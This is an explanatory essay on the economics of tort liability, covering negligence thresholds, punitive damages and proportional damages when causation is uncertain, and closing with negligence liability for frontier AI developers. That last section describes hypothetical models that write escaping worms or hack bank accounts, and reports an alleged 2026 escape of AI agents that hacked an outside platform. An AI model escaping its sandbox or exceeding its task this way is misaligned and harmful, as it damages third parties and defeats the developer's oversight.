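A rule that holds firms liable only for recklessness may also discourage them from studying their own risks if victims must prove that the firm knew of the danger. A study of how much damage an explosion could do would help a firm decide which precautions to buy, but it would also give plaintiffs evidence. Courts can reduce the incentive to remain ignorant by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would first have to establish that the ignorance was deliberate.

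One argument for these gates is that courts make mistakes. The firm in the earlier example bought a wasteful safety measure because it expected a court to demand it. Few courts would call the absence of that measure gross negligence, so a gate would save the firm the expense, but it would also let the firm leave out the wall. Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how often courts demand useless precautions and how much harm the useful ones prevent. Useful precautions prevent a lot of harm in activities that could cause disasters.

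Another argument is that a firm that keeps only part of the value it creates may shut down if it has to pay for full safety. Suppose the plant earns 250,000 dollars a year before safety costs and makes a cheap medicine worth another 900,000 to other people. It closes under ordinary negligence, because the wall costs 300,000. With a gate, it stays open without a wall, and its total benefits of 1.15 million exceed the expected harm by 150,000.

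The government could instead keep ordinary negligence and pay the firm 100,000 dollars a year. The firm would then stay open and build the wall. The net benefit to society would be 450,000 dollars, because the payment only transfers money. The gate also works as a subsidy, but accident victims pay for it, and the firm receives it whether or not it operates safely. The argument for a gate is stronger when a passer-by gives first aid. Nobody can arrange a subsidy at the roadside, and the rescuer can harm only one patient, so many American states excuse ordinary negligence in an emergency.

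### Dividing the loss by fault

Other rules vary the payment with fault. The most common in American accident law is comparative negligence, which applies when the victim was careless too. The defendant pays a share of the harm equal to its share of the responsibility. If an explosion does $100 million of harm and the court finds the firm 70% responsible, the firm pays $70 million. Kolber notes that most jurisdictions have switched to some form of this rule from the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed even slightly to the accident recovered nothing.

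Some jurisdictions keep a threshold within this rule by allowing plaintiffs to recover only if the defendant was responsible for more than half of the injury. The firm would then pay 51 million dollars if its share were 51%, but nothing if it were 49%.

Comparative negligence measures the defendant's fault only against the victim's. If the victims did nothing wrong, a negligent defendant pays for all the harm, whether its lapse was slight or gross. A defendant that took due care pays nothing, however careless the victims were. The rule therefore changes very little for people who simply live near a plant.

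Under some European codes, courts adjust compensation to the injurer's degree of fault, even when the victim is blameless. Under article 43 of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* (1911), the judge sets the type and amount of compensation after weighing the circumstances and the degree of fault. The article gives no formula. Swiss law has no punitive damages, so compensation can be less than the loss but never more. Grading by fault in effect reduces what injurers pay when they were only slightly careless.

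This discount would have to be large to change the firm's decision about the wall. If a judge regarded the missing wall as a minor fault and awarded 60% of the harm, the firm would still expect to pay 600,000 dollars a year in damages, twice the price of the wall.

Under Austria's General Civil Code of 1811, the types of loss an injurer must compensate depend on the degree of fault. Sections 1323 and 1324 generally require a slightly negligent injurer to pay only for the actual damage, while one who acted intentionally or with gross negligence must also pay for lost profits. A slightly negligent firm therefore has no financial reason to reduce lost profits, for example by helping neighbouring businesses to reopen quickly after an explosion. Because the code has only two levels of liability, the amount owed can depend heavily on whether a court classifies the negligence as slight or gross.

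Germany replaced a threshold with a graded rule in its Insurance Contract Act of 2008. Previously, insurers paid nothing to property owners who caused a loss through gross negligence, but paid the full claim if the owner was merely negligent. Under section 81 of the new act, the insurer may reduce its payment to a grossly negligent owner in proportion to the seriousness of the fault. Insurers still pay in full for losses caused by ordinary negligence and nothing for those caused intentionally.

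Suppose a fire does 1 million euros of damage to a warehouse after its owner leaves a heater running. If a court finds gross negligence and considers a 40% reduction appropriate, the owner receives 600,000 euros. Under the old law, the owner would have received nothing, or the full million if the court had called the same conduct ordinary negligence.

The reform has mixed effects on the severity of fires. An owner who expects a 40% reduction in the insurance payout saves 40 cents for each euro of damage that sprinklers prevent. Under the old law, that owner would have saved a full euro if the claim was certain to be refused and nothing if it was certain to be paid in full. Grading therefore weakens the incentive to limit damage for owners who know they are grossly careless. It strengthens the incentive for owners near the threshold only if they previously expected that they would probably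 be paid.

The same reasoning applies to any rule under which an injurer pays a share r of the harm that rises with its fault. If a precaution lowers the harm from h₁ to h₂ and the injurer's share from r₁ to r₂, it saves the injurer, per accident,

r₂(h₁ − h₂) + (r₁ − r₂)h₁.

The first term is what the firm saves because the accident is smaller. The second is what it saves by appearing less at fault, and it applies to the whole harm. If a court cannot observe the precaution, taking it does not change the firm's share of the harm, so the second term disappears. The plant's drills prevent harm worth only twice what they cost, so the firm will run them only if it expects to pay more than half of the harm even after building the wall. But a firm that has built the wall has met every standard the court can check, so charging it half the harm would move the rule most of the way to strict liability.

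### Punitive damages

American courts originally awarded punitive damages only for malice or for wilful and wanton conduct. According to *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, the standard formulas now range from intending harm to recklessly disregarding other people's interests, and gross negligence is typically not enough. A 1986 article available from the Cato Institute found punitive awards in only 2% of the appellate accident cases it examined, a tenth of the rate for intentional wrongs. Of the 13 accident cases with such awards, 11 had plain evidence of recklessness or gross negligence. The true rate is probably even lower, since defendants are more likely to appeal when a court punishes them for an accident.

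Liability jumps when care falls below the required level, which helps explain why courts might reserve awards above ordinary damages for deliberate fault. A firm that expects to pay full damages loses money by leaving out a worthwhile precaution. If it knowingly does so anyway, it probably expects to escape some of its liability, or gains something from the harm that society does not want to protect, such as the satisfaction of hurting an enemy. Ordinary damages do not deter such a firm, so there is a case for adding to them. An accidental lapse does not suggest either motive, and higher damages for it might only make careful people too cautious.

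Calandrillo (2012) objects that this makes too much of moral blame. He argues that punitive damages should make up for the times a defendant escaped liability, whether or not its behaviour was outrageous. Shavell's proposal to multiply damages when some victims never sue follows the same reasoning. If victims traced only one accident in four to the firm that caused it, courts would multiply the firm's damages by four. If courts did so only for reprehensible conduct, other firms would still pay an average of 25 cents per dollar of harm.

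Calandrillo also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much and raise prices. As with any excessive damages, this danger is greater under strict liability than under a clear negligence standard. Under his own rule, even a reckless owner would pay little more than compensation for a conspicuous disaster such as an explosion, because it is hard to hide and the multiplier would be close to one.

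The way a court calculates punitive damages matters as much for severity as the fault that justifies them. Suppose a court would find the plant's owner reckless for having no wall. If it added a fixed 50 million dollars to the compensation, the owner would pay 150 million without drills and 130 million with them. The drills would save the owner 20 million per accident, the same as without punitive damages. If the court doubled the compensation instead, the owner would pay 200 million without drills and 160 million with them, so the drills would save 40 million. Both methods give the owner more reason to build the wall and avoid a finding of recklessness, but only doubling the compensation increases marginal liability. Neither method gives any further incentive to an owner whom compensation alone would bankrupt.

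Courts have little to guide them on how large punitive damages should be. Cooter (1999) argues in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that social norms are a better guide to when such damages are needed than to their size. When people's willingness to follow a norm depends on whether others follow it, a court's public anger can help by signalling that the court will enforce the norm. That effect need not depend on the size of the award. Where a norm is already stable, Cooter holds that sanctions deter at the margin, so the amount matters. Weil has proposed punitive damages for AI developers on different grounds, relating to harms too large for anyone to pay for.

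### Smooth and bumpy laws

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, makes a general argument for grading. He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in what it measures leads to a gradual change in the result, as with a dimmer switch. A law is bumpy if most changes have no effect but one small change has a large effect, as with an ordinary light switch. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. In some American states, selling drugs 999 feet from a school brings a longer sentence than selling them 1,001 feet away.

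Kolber argues that the main theories of punishment call for smooth laws. If offenders deserve punishment in proportion to their culpability, a slightly more culpable offender deserves slightly more punishment. If the aim is to prevent crime, a slightly more dangerous offender usually warrants slightly more. A bumpy law has to round these amounts up or down, which can change a sentence by years. Smooth laws also limit the damage from drawing a line in the wrong place, since a small error in the line leads to only a small error in the result.

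Kolber gives negligence in tort law as an example of a "bumpy" rule, because the compensation owed jumps from nothing to the full amount when conduct becomes unreasonable. He thinks the rule's defenders should be able to justify the jump, but he does not conclude that the rule is wrong. Economists justify it on the grounds that it gives injurers more incentive than they need to take reasonable care, so errors in damages are less likely to change their behavior. However, the extra incentive also makes injurers comply with a standard that is too strict.

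Suppose again that a court wrongly includes the wasteful $150,000 measure in due care. The table compares ordinary negligence with a graded rule under which the firm pays 80% of the harm if it has no wall, 20% if it has the wall but not the measure, and nothing if it has both. The court cannot see the drills.

| Precautions | Firm's yearly cost, ordinary negligence | Firm's yearly cost, graded by fault |
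|---|---|---|
| Neither wall nor drills | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Drills only | 900,000 | 740,000 |
| Wall only | 700,000 | 380,000 |
| Wall and drills | 600,000 | 440,000 |
| Wall and wasteful measure | 450,000 | 450,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, the firm buys the wasteful measure. Under the graded rule, it builds only the wall, because falling slightly short of the mistaken standard costs it just 80,000 dollars a year. Here Kolber's point about small errors applies to incentives as well as fairness. But the graded rule still fails to make the firm run the drills, and its effect depends on the court choosing suitable percentages. If the court made the firm pay only 25% of the damages for a missing wall, the firm would expect to pay 250,000 dollars a year and would not build one.

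Kolber acknowledges four disadvantages of smooth laws. Courts have to establish how far someone went past a line, which costs more than establishing that they crossed it. Some jumps are hard to remove, such as the difference between no nights in prison and one. Fixed penalties may give people clearer notice, and they limit judges' discretion, which can reduce racial and other biases. For a firm planning its precautions, less clear notice is probably the most serious disadvantage, because the firm can calculate what a wall will save only if it can predict the percentages.

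In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg (2021) accepts that smooth laws are preferable in principle but doubts that criminal law can be made smooth. Prison differs in kind from other punishments, and the stigma of a conviction can far outlast the sentence and be much the same for minor and serious felonies. Neither problem applies directly to damages because, as she points out, money can be divided almost without limit. But a firm might still face something like stigma. Even if a court reduced an award to match the firm's modest fault, customers and insurers might react to the word "negligent" much as they would after a larger award.

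Her third objection applies more directly to tort law. A scale of reasonableness needs a baseline, and people disagree about whose viewpoint should set it. In homicide cases, courts traditionally treated a husband who killed on discovering adultery more leniently than a woman who killed an abusive husband in his sleep, because she had time to cool off. Eisenberg allows that such a line may be easier to administer, though it favours one group's experience. In the plant example, even with more steps on the scale, a court would still have to decide whether to judge a small firm against other small firms or against the safest company in the industry.

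Katz and Sandroni doubt that a scale of fault exists in difficult cases. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who asks which is more of a crowd, 1,000 people scattered across Hyde Park or six people shouting outside a government building. Adding a seventh person to the six makes that group more of a crowd, but not clearly more of one than the thousand. Fault also has several components, so a firm with a wall but blocked emergency exits might be more or less at fault than one with clear exits but no wall. A court that had to assign percentages might have no good basis for them.

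In the plant example, the omissions can be compared by expected harm because each has a cost in dollars. Real courts rarely have those figures before an accident. Afterwards they can at least count the injuries and damaged buildings, so a payment that rises with the harm takes less guesswork to set than one that rises with fault.

The fairness argument for smooth laws also does not settle whether the payment should rise with the harm. Kolber describes two equally drunk drivers who swerve equally dangerously, but only one of them kills a skateboarder. Some philosophers think that driver deserves more punishment, while others think both deserve the same because they differ only in luck. Punishment can rise smoothly with culpability on either view, but on the second view it should not depend on the harm that actually occurred.

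A tort rule built on the second view would charge two equally culpable firms the same amount, even if one caused a mild accident and the other a catastrophic one. If the court measured culpability by the expected harm from the risk each firm took, a firm with a wall would pay less than one without, so the rule would still reward mitigation the court could see. The drills would save the firm nothing, because they reduce the actual harm without changing the court's view of its fault.

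## All-or-nothing and proportional damages when causation is uncertain

A firm pays nothing, however careless it was, if nobody can show that it caused the harm. The cause is rarely in doubt when a car hits a pedestrian, but when someone who lives near a chemical plant develops cancer, the cause may be the plant's discharges, smoking or medical X-rays, and often no test can tell which. Courts then have to rely on statistics about groups of people. Daughety and Reinganum (2010) note in *Population-Based Liability Determination* that such evidence has been prominent in American cases about radiation, smoking, the anti-nausea drug Bendectin and Agent Orange.

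Courts in common-law countries normally apply the preponderance rule. If c is the probability that the defendant caused harm h, damages are

D = h if c is more than 50%, and 0 otherwise.

Under proportional liability,

D = c × h.

Writers use "proportional" for two different rules. One rule reduces damages because the defendant may not have caused the harm, the other because the defendant may not have been careless. Uncertainty about causation affects behaviour differently from uncertainty about carelessness, which explains part of the disagreement about which rule is better.

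### A polluter and the cancer rate

Suppose a town would have 100 cancer cases without pollution, each causing $1 million of harm, and a strictly liable plant adds to that number. Nobody can tell which cases the plant caused. If there are 140 cases in all, the plant caused 40 of them, so the probability that it caused any particular case is 40/140, or about 29%.

| Cases in the town | Cases the plant caused | Probability of causation | Plant pays, preponderance rule | Plant pays, proportional rule |
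|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | 0 | 40 million |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 100 million |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | 250 million | 150 million |

Under the preponderance rule, the plant that causes 40 cases wins every lawsuit. Saul Levmore and Daniel Farber called this the problem of recurring misses. The plant that causes 150 cases pays for all 250, including the 100 people who would have fallen ill anyway.

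Suppose a filter would reduce the number of cases the plant causes from 150 to 100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would prevent $50 million of harm but save the plant $250 million, so the plant might pay far too much for it. A second filter that cut the number from 100 to 40 would prevent $60 million of harm but save the plant nothing. Under the proportional rule, the filters would save the plant $50 million and $60 million, exactly the harm they prevent.

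Under the preponderance rule, the plant is therefore liable only if it more than doubles the town's original cancer rate, which it does not control. In a town that would have had 300 cases without the plant, it could cause 150 more and never pay damages.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, gave the general argument for proportional damages. In his model, some accidents have a clear cause and others are ambiguous. Let p be the probability that a firm causes an accident and n the probability that nature causes one. A share α of the firm's accidents and a share β of the natural ones look ambiguous. In an ambiguous case, the probability that the firm was the cause is

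c = pα / (pα + nβ).

Under strict liability with proportional damages, the firm pays h in clear cases and ch in ambiguous ones, so it expects to pay

p(1 − α)h + (pα + nβ)ch = ph,

which is the expected harm it causes.

In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does 1,000 of harm. A firm has a 30% chance of causing one, and natural causes have a 10% chance. The cause is ambiguous in two-thirds of the firm's accidents and half of the natural ones, so the firm is 80% likely to have caused an ambiguous accident. The preponderance rule therefore makes it liable for all ambiguous accidents, and it expects to pay 350 although it causes only 300 of expected harm. If care would lower the firm's own risk to 6%, the probability that it caused an ambiguous accident would fall to 44%. It would no longer be liable for those accidents and would expect to pay only 20. The firm would therefore spend up to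 330 on care that prevents 240 of expected harm.

In another example, the natural risk is 30% and care lowers the firm's risk from 10% to 8%. The firm never pays in ambiguous cases, which make up half of the accidents it causes. Care reduces expected harm by 20 but the firm's expected liability by only 10.

Negligence makes these errors less serious. A firm that is sued for too many accidents has no reason to take excessive care, because it owes nothing once it meets the standard. But it may still take too little care. In Shavell's example, care costs 18 and prevents 20 of expected harm. A careless firm escapes liability in half the accidents it causes, so it expects to pay only 15 and doesn't take care. Under proportional damages, it would expect to pay 30 and would take care.

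Firms can also escape liability when it is unclear which of them caused an accident. Suppose each of two firms would gain 75 from an activity that causes 100 in expected harm. If both operate, the cause of half the accidents is uncertain, and each firm is exactly 50% likely to have caused any one of them. Neither firm pays for those accidents, so each expects to pay only 50 in damages, and both go ahead.

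### Making illnesses milder

Every accident in Shavell's model does the same harm, so care can prevent accidents but can't make them less severe. But suppose the plant that causes 150 cancers could switch to a solvent whose cancers are easier to treat, so that each does $900,000 of harm instead of $1 million. The switch would reduce the harm the plant causes by $15 million.

Under the preponderance rule, the plant pays for all the harm in the town, so it saves the full 15 million, compared with only 9 million under a proportional rule that applies the same 60% to every patient. For the plant that causes 40 cancers, the switch would prevent 4 million of harm, but the plant would save nothing under the preponderance rule and about 1.1 million under the proportional one.

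A court can correct this by calculating the probability separately for mild and severe cases. It would then find a higher probability that the plant caused the milder cancers, and the plant's total payment would again equal the harm it caused. But the court would need good evidence of how severe the cancers from each source tend to be.

Some measures help every patient, whatever caused the illness. Suppose the plant could pay for screening that reduced the harm from every cancer in the town by a tenth. With 250 cases, the screening would reduce victims' losses by 25 million dollars. The plant's damages would fall by the full 25 million under the preponderance rule but by only 15 million under the proportional rule. With 140 cases, victims' losses would fall by 14 million, but the plant would save nothing under the preponderance rule and 4 million under the proportional rule. The preponderance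 rule can therefore encourage more mitigation than the proportional rule, but only from defendants that expect to be held liable.

A similar problem arises when courts divide liability by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California case about the drug DES, victims could not tell which company had made the pills that harmed them. The court made each manufacturer liable for a fraction of every victim's harm, proportional to its market share (Ben-Shahar, 1997, *Causation and Forseeability*).

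Marino objected in 1991 that market-share liability does not fully reward a company for preventing injuries. Suppose a company with 40% of the market causes 40 of 100 injuries, then halves its own number to 20. If its market share stays at 40%, it pays for 32 of the 80 remaining injuries. It has prevented 20 injuries, but it pays for only 8 fewer. The problem comes from using market share to measure causation. A court that recalculated the company's share of the injuries as a quarter would charge it for the 20 it caused.

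### Errors, evidence and legal costs

David Kaye defended the preponderance rule in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* (1982), arguing that it minimises the cost of mistaken judgments. Ben-Shahar illustrates the argument with a defendant who is 40% likely to have caused 100 dollars of harm. If the court awards nothing, there is a 40% chance that the award is 100 dollars too low, so the expected error is 40 dollars. If it awards 40 dollars, there is a 40% chance that the award is 60 dollars too low and a 60% chance that it is 40 dollars too high, so the expected error is 48 dollars.

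Shavell replies that errors matter mainly because of their consequences. If several firms make the same carcinogen and none is more than 50% likely to have harmed any particular victim, holding none of them liable minimises errors. But the firms would then have no reason to make the product safer.

The practical objections are stronger. Proportional liability encourages people with weak cases to sue, and to sue everyone who might have harmed them. The parties also have more to argue about, because the exact probability affects the award in every case. Shavell therefore recommends proportional damages only where uncertainty about causation is common, as with many environmental and health risks. The choice between the rules makes no difference when the source of the harm is obvious, as it can be with an explosion.

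Levmore adds that the preponderance rule gives plaintiffs more reason to find out who harmed them, because they get nothing if they fail. This argument is weaker when the defendant has the better evidence. Porat and Stein propose holding liable whoever created the uncertainty or could best have prevented it. A plant that kept no records of its discharges could then not benefit from the missing evidence.

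### Insolvent injurers and mistaken standards

Under negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm, rather than its activity as a whole. With s for due care, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, calculate the probability of this as

(p(x) − p(s)) / p(x).

If carelessness raises the risk of an accident from 20% to 50%, the probability that it caused an accident that occurred is 60%, and a court applying the preponderance rule awards full damages. If it raises the risk from 40% to 50%, that probability is only 20%, and a court that applied the rule strictly would never hold the injurer liable.

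Stremitzer and Tabbach compare proportional damages with two other negligence rules. One makes a careless injurer pay for every accident, and the other, the Grady-Kahan correction, only for accidents that due care would have prevented. They argue that proportional damages work better when injurers cannot pay in full or when courts demand too much care.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and care costing $18 million lowers its probability from 50% to 20%. The court requires that care, but the injurer has only $50 million. If the court can identify the accidents that care would have prevented, and holds the injurer liable only for those, a careless injurer has a 30% chance of losing its $50 million. Its expected loss of $15 million is less than the cost of care, so it takes no care.

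Under proportional damages, the same injurer owes 60 million dollars after every accident. It can pay only 50 million, and accidents happen half the time, so it expects to lose 25 million and takes care instead. An injurer that could pay in full would expect to pay 30 million under either rule. The proportional rule spreads that sum over more accidents, so each award is smaller and limited assets matter less. In this example, the injurer needs assets of 60 million to have a reason to take care under the corrected rule, but only 36 million under proportional damages.

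Stremitzer and Tabbach give a formula for this minimum when the standard is right. For each level of care below the standard, the formula divides the money saved by falling short by the probability of an accident. The minimum is the largest result, which here is 18 million divided by 0.5, or 36 million. They suggest that legislators could use the formula to set minimum capital or insurance requirements.

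Suppose the court also requires a wasteful extra measure, which costs another 15 million dollars and lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. If careless injurers pay for every accident, an injurer with ample funds takes the measure, because complying costs 33 million, while ordinary care plus a 20% chance of paying 100 million costs 38 million. Under proportional damages, an injurer that takes ordinary care owes only half the harm, so ordinary care costs it 28 million in total and it skips the extra measure. Under this rule, the court's mistake raises the assets needed to induce ordinary care from 36 million to 56 million, which is still less than the 60 million needed under strict liability.

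Proportional damages are less attractive when the standard of care is too low. An injurer that can pay in full then takes only the care the standard requires, whereas strict liability would lead it to take optimal care. Poorer injurers may still take more care under the proportional rule, so which rule is better depends on how far the standard is below the optimal level and how much money injurers have.

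Stremitzer and Tabbach conclude that courts should refuse evidence linking a particular injury to the defendant's carelessness, even if it is free. Admitting such evidence would make liability less frequent but each damages award larger, which would weaken deterrence for injurers with few assets. If courts refused it, however, a victim who could prove her case would be compensated for only part of her loss, which is hard to reconcile with corrective justice.

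Their model, like Shavell's, deals with care that prevents accidents. For care that makes accidents milder, such as the containment wall, the Grady-Kahan correction already has the same advantage, because a careless firm owes damages for part of the harm after every accident rather than for all of the harm after some accidents.

### Doubt about whether care was due

*All-or-Nothing versus Proportionate Damages* (Leshem and Miller, 2009) compares the two rules when a court is unsure whether the defendant is liable. Under proportionate damages, for example, a court that thinks there is a 75% chance that the defendant is liable awards 75% of the damages. The model covers defendants' decisions to obey the law, imperfect evidence and settlement. Leshem and Miller find that all-or-nothing damages usually produce the most compliance but may also lead to more litigation.

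The plant example shows how this can happen. Suppose a court would think it 70% likely that the firm was negligent if it had no wall, and 30% likely if it had one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the firm expects to pay 1 million dollars a year without the wall and only the wall's cost of 300,000 dollars with it. Under proportional damages, the firm's yearly cost is 700,000 dollars without the wall and 420,000 with it. The firm builds the wall under either rule, but building it saves 700,000 dollars a year under the all-or-nothing rule and only 280,000 under proportional damages. If victims sued only half the time, the firm would still build the wall under the all-or-nothing rule but not under the proportional one.

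The comparison reverses if the evidence is usually too weak to reach 50%. Suppose the court would think negligence 45% likely without the wall and 10% likely with it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the firm would never pay damages, so it would not build the wall. Under proportional damages, it would pay 450,000 dollars a year without the wall and 340,000 with it, including the cost of the wall, so it would build.

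Stremitzer and Tabbach object that Leshem and Miller assume injurers can pay and implicitly assume that courts set the right standard. If the standard is too high, more compliance means more waste. *Negligence-Based Proportional Liability* claims that proportional damages produce more compliance than any other liability rule. But that article discounts damages by the probability that negligence caused the harm, so it does not directly contradict a result about doubt over whether the injurer was negligent.

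Proportional damages also affect a firm that has met the standard. In the 70% and 30% example, a firm with the wall pays 30 cents for each dollar of harm, so it has reason to take further measures to reduce severity if they cost less than 30 cents per dollar of harm prevented. The drills cost 50 cents, so it still skips them. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would skip even the cheaper measures. A rule that gives firms more reason to comply can give them less reason to limit severity once they have complied.

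### How much the parties spend on the trial

De Mot and Miceli (2014), in *Comparing All-Or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages*, point out that Leshem and Miller's results depend on one side having private information, and that their model holds legal spending fixed. De Mot and Miceli instead let both sides choose how much to spend on evidence. Let F measure the strength of the facts against the defendant, from 0 to 1, with one half for a defendant who took just enough care. If the plaintiff makes an effort X, the defendant makes an effort Y and the court's initial belief in negligence is P₀, its final belief is

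P₁ = P₀XF / [P₀XF + (1 − P₀)Y(1 − F)].

The parties do not know which way the court leans, so De Mot and Miceli treat P₀ as equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

When evidence costs both sides the same, Leshem and Miller's formulas imply that a careless defendant with F at 0.7 expects to pay 70% of the damages under the all-or-nothing rule and about 64% under the proportional rule. A careful defendant with F at 0.3 expects to pay 30% under the all-or-nothing rule and about 36% under the proportional rule. The all-or-nothing rule therefore distinguishes better between careless and careful defendants, which supports Leshem and Miller's conclusion.

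All-or-nothing damages also lead to larger legal bills in most cases. When F is one half, each side spends a quarter of the damages on the trial under the all-or-nothing rule and a sixth under the proportional rule. Spending is higher under the proportional rule only when the facts are very one-sided, and such cases usually settle. If the side with the stronger case can find evidence more cheaply, as one might expect when it is telling the truth, the gap in spending between the two rules shrinks, but they differ more in how they treat careful and careless defendants.

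This spending rises with the damages, so it makes a severe accident more expensive for the defendant. When F is one half, each extra dollar of harm costs the defendant 75 cents in expected damages and legal fees under the all-or-nothing rule, and about 67 cents under the proportional rule. Either amount would make the drills worthwhile. But De Mot and Miceli take the defendant's care as given, so any effect on precautions has to be inferred from their simulations.

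### When partial recovery is justified

Pelled (2021), in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, reconciles many of these results by asking what the parties themselves know.

Sometimes neither the parties nor the court knows what caused the harm, as in some cancer cases. Pelled favours proportional damages here, for the reasons Shavell gave. Some courts already award them under the lost-chance doctrine, which lets a plaintiff recover the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it.

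In other cases, one party knows a fact that it cannot credibly prove. The plant's owner knows whether it ran the drills, but a court may not believe its records. Pelled finds that the informed party complies less under proportional damages than under all-or-nothing damages. Proportional damages are therefore better when uncertainty would otherwise cause too much care and worse when it would cause too little.

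Pelled prefers the preponderance rule when both parties know what happened and only the court does not. An extreme story can change a proportional award even if it is unlikely to be true, so each side has reason to exaggerate. Under the preponderance rule, each side benefits from telling the more convincing story, which is usually easier if the story is true.

This classification does not settle every disagreement. Pelled notes that Dominique Demougin and Claude Fluet have argued in several articles that the preponderance rule gives better incentives. Pelled concludes that corrective justice favours the preponderance rule in most disputes, including some where courts now award proportional damages.

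The choice between rules also arises when the amount of harm is uncertain. Pelled shows that awarding the median estimate is then equivalent to the preponderance rule, and awarding the average is equivalent to proportional liability. Suppose a court thinks it 60% likely that an accident did 20 million dollars of harm and 40% likely that it did 120 million. The median is 20 million and the average is 60 million. A precaution that reduced the larger figure to 80 million would lower the average to 44 million but leave the median unchanged. Pelled argues that corrective justice supports awarding the median. However, an injurer that expected courts to do so would have less reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

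### Stepwise liability

In *Stepwise Liability*, Lavie proposes a rule between all-or-nothing and proportional damages. An American plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss, which tests the written complaint, and a motion for summary judgment, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Lavie supposes that these stages require probabilities of about 20% and 35%, respectively. A plaintiff who passed only the first would be entitled to 20% of the damages, one who also passed the second to 35%, and one who won at trial to the full amount.

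In one version, plaintiffs keep any partial award they have won even if they lose at a later stage. In the other, they must either take the partial award or risk it by continuing. Under the first version, the plant that causes 40 cancers would pay 28 million dollars, because its 29% probability of causation is high enough only for the first stage. The plant that causes 100 would pay 70 million, and the one that causes 150 would pay 250 million. The filter that prevents 60 cases would save the plant 42 million dollars instead of nothing, but the one that prevents 50 would still save 180 million, far more than the harm it prevents.

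Judges would not have to state a probability, and plaintiffs with little money could collect something without a full trial. Lavie acknowledges that the rule could attract weak claims, raise legal costs and deter too much, though lower percentages would reduce the excess deterrence. Michael Abramowicz and Mark Spottswood have proposed other compromises, in which awards vary with the probability in close cases but are all or nothing, or nearly so, in clear ones.

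Lavie's rule works best when the parties agree on the amount of harm. If they disagree, a court cannot award 20% of the damages at the start of a case, and Lavie would let the judge set the rule aside. After a large accident, the amount is often a main point of dispute.

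## Negligence and strict liability for frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so victims do not need a special statute to sue a developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives three examples of how a developer might fail to take such care. Researchers testing a model might prompt it to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. A user might tell a released model to make money, and the model might hack into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Or a criminal might build a worm with a model that the developer released without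 checking how people could misuse it.

In all three cases the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury, and in the third that the criminal alone is to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that many courts would let a jury decide, partly because AI companies themselves warn about misuse. Other courts might not, since some have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. The developer could also argue that the model's own unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain of causation. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives this defence little weight because he thinks a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

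A careless developer may still owe less than the harm it caused. Courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the damage from an attack on a payment network. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Like a cap, such limits lower marginal liability most for the worst accidents.

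### What reasonable care might require

Juries usually decide what reasonable care required. They can treat a departure from the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence. Choi explains that under the ordinary standard, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common technique or excuse itself by showing that the whole industry was lax. But it does not have to adopt research too new to be established practice.

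The obvious precautions a frontier developer could take are testing a model for dangerous capabilities, adding safeguards against misuse, releasing it in stages and monitoring how people use it. Secure storage of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, also matters because anyone who steals them can run a copy.

Testing, safeguards and secure storage mainly make harm less likely. A test may show that a model will help plan an attack, and a filter that blocks such requests will stop some attackers, but neither does much to limit the damage once an attacker gets through. Staged release and monitoring do more to limit how severe the harm is. If a developer gives a new model to a thousand customers before offering it to a million, a hidden fault can hurt fewer people before somebody notices it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can watch for an attack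 and cut off the attacker partway through, which they can no longer do if the developer publishes the weights.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. It also alleges that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. Faster detection might have shortened the attack, though it would not have made the escape less likely.

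Courts can observe some of these precautions more easily than others. Records will show when a developer released a model and whether it had a filter. They are less likely to show how attentively staff read the alerts or how well they had practised shutting a system down. The latter precautions are like the emergency drills at the plant, and a negligence rule gives developers little reason to take them.

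Choi also considers customary care, a more lenient standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Under it, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field, which can be the practice of a minority school. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to explain in court what the industry does. But the industry would set its own standard, so if no leading developer released its models in stages, a developer that skipped this precaution would owe nothing for the extra damage.

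### The first lawsuits

Most of the early cases concern harm to one person or a few people. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company also attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of the chatbot.

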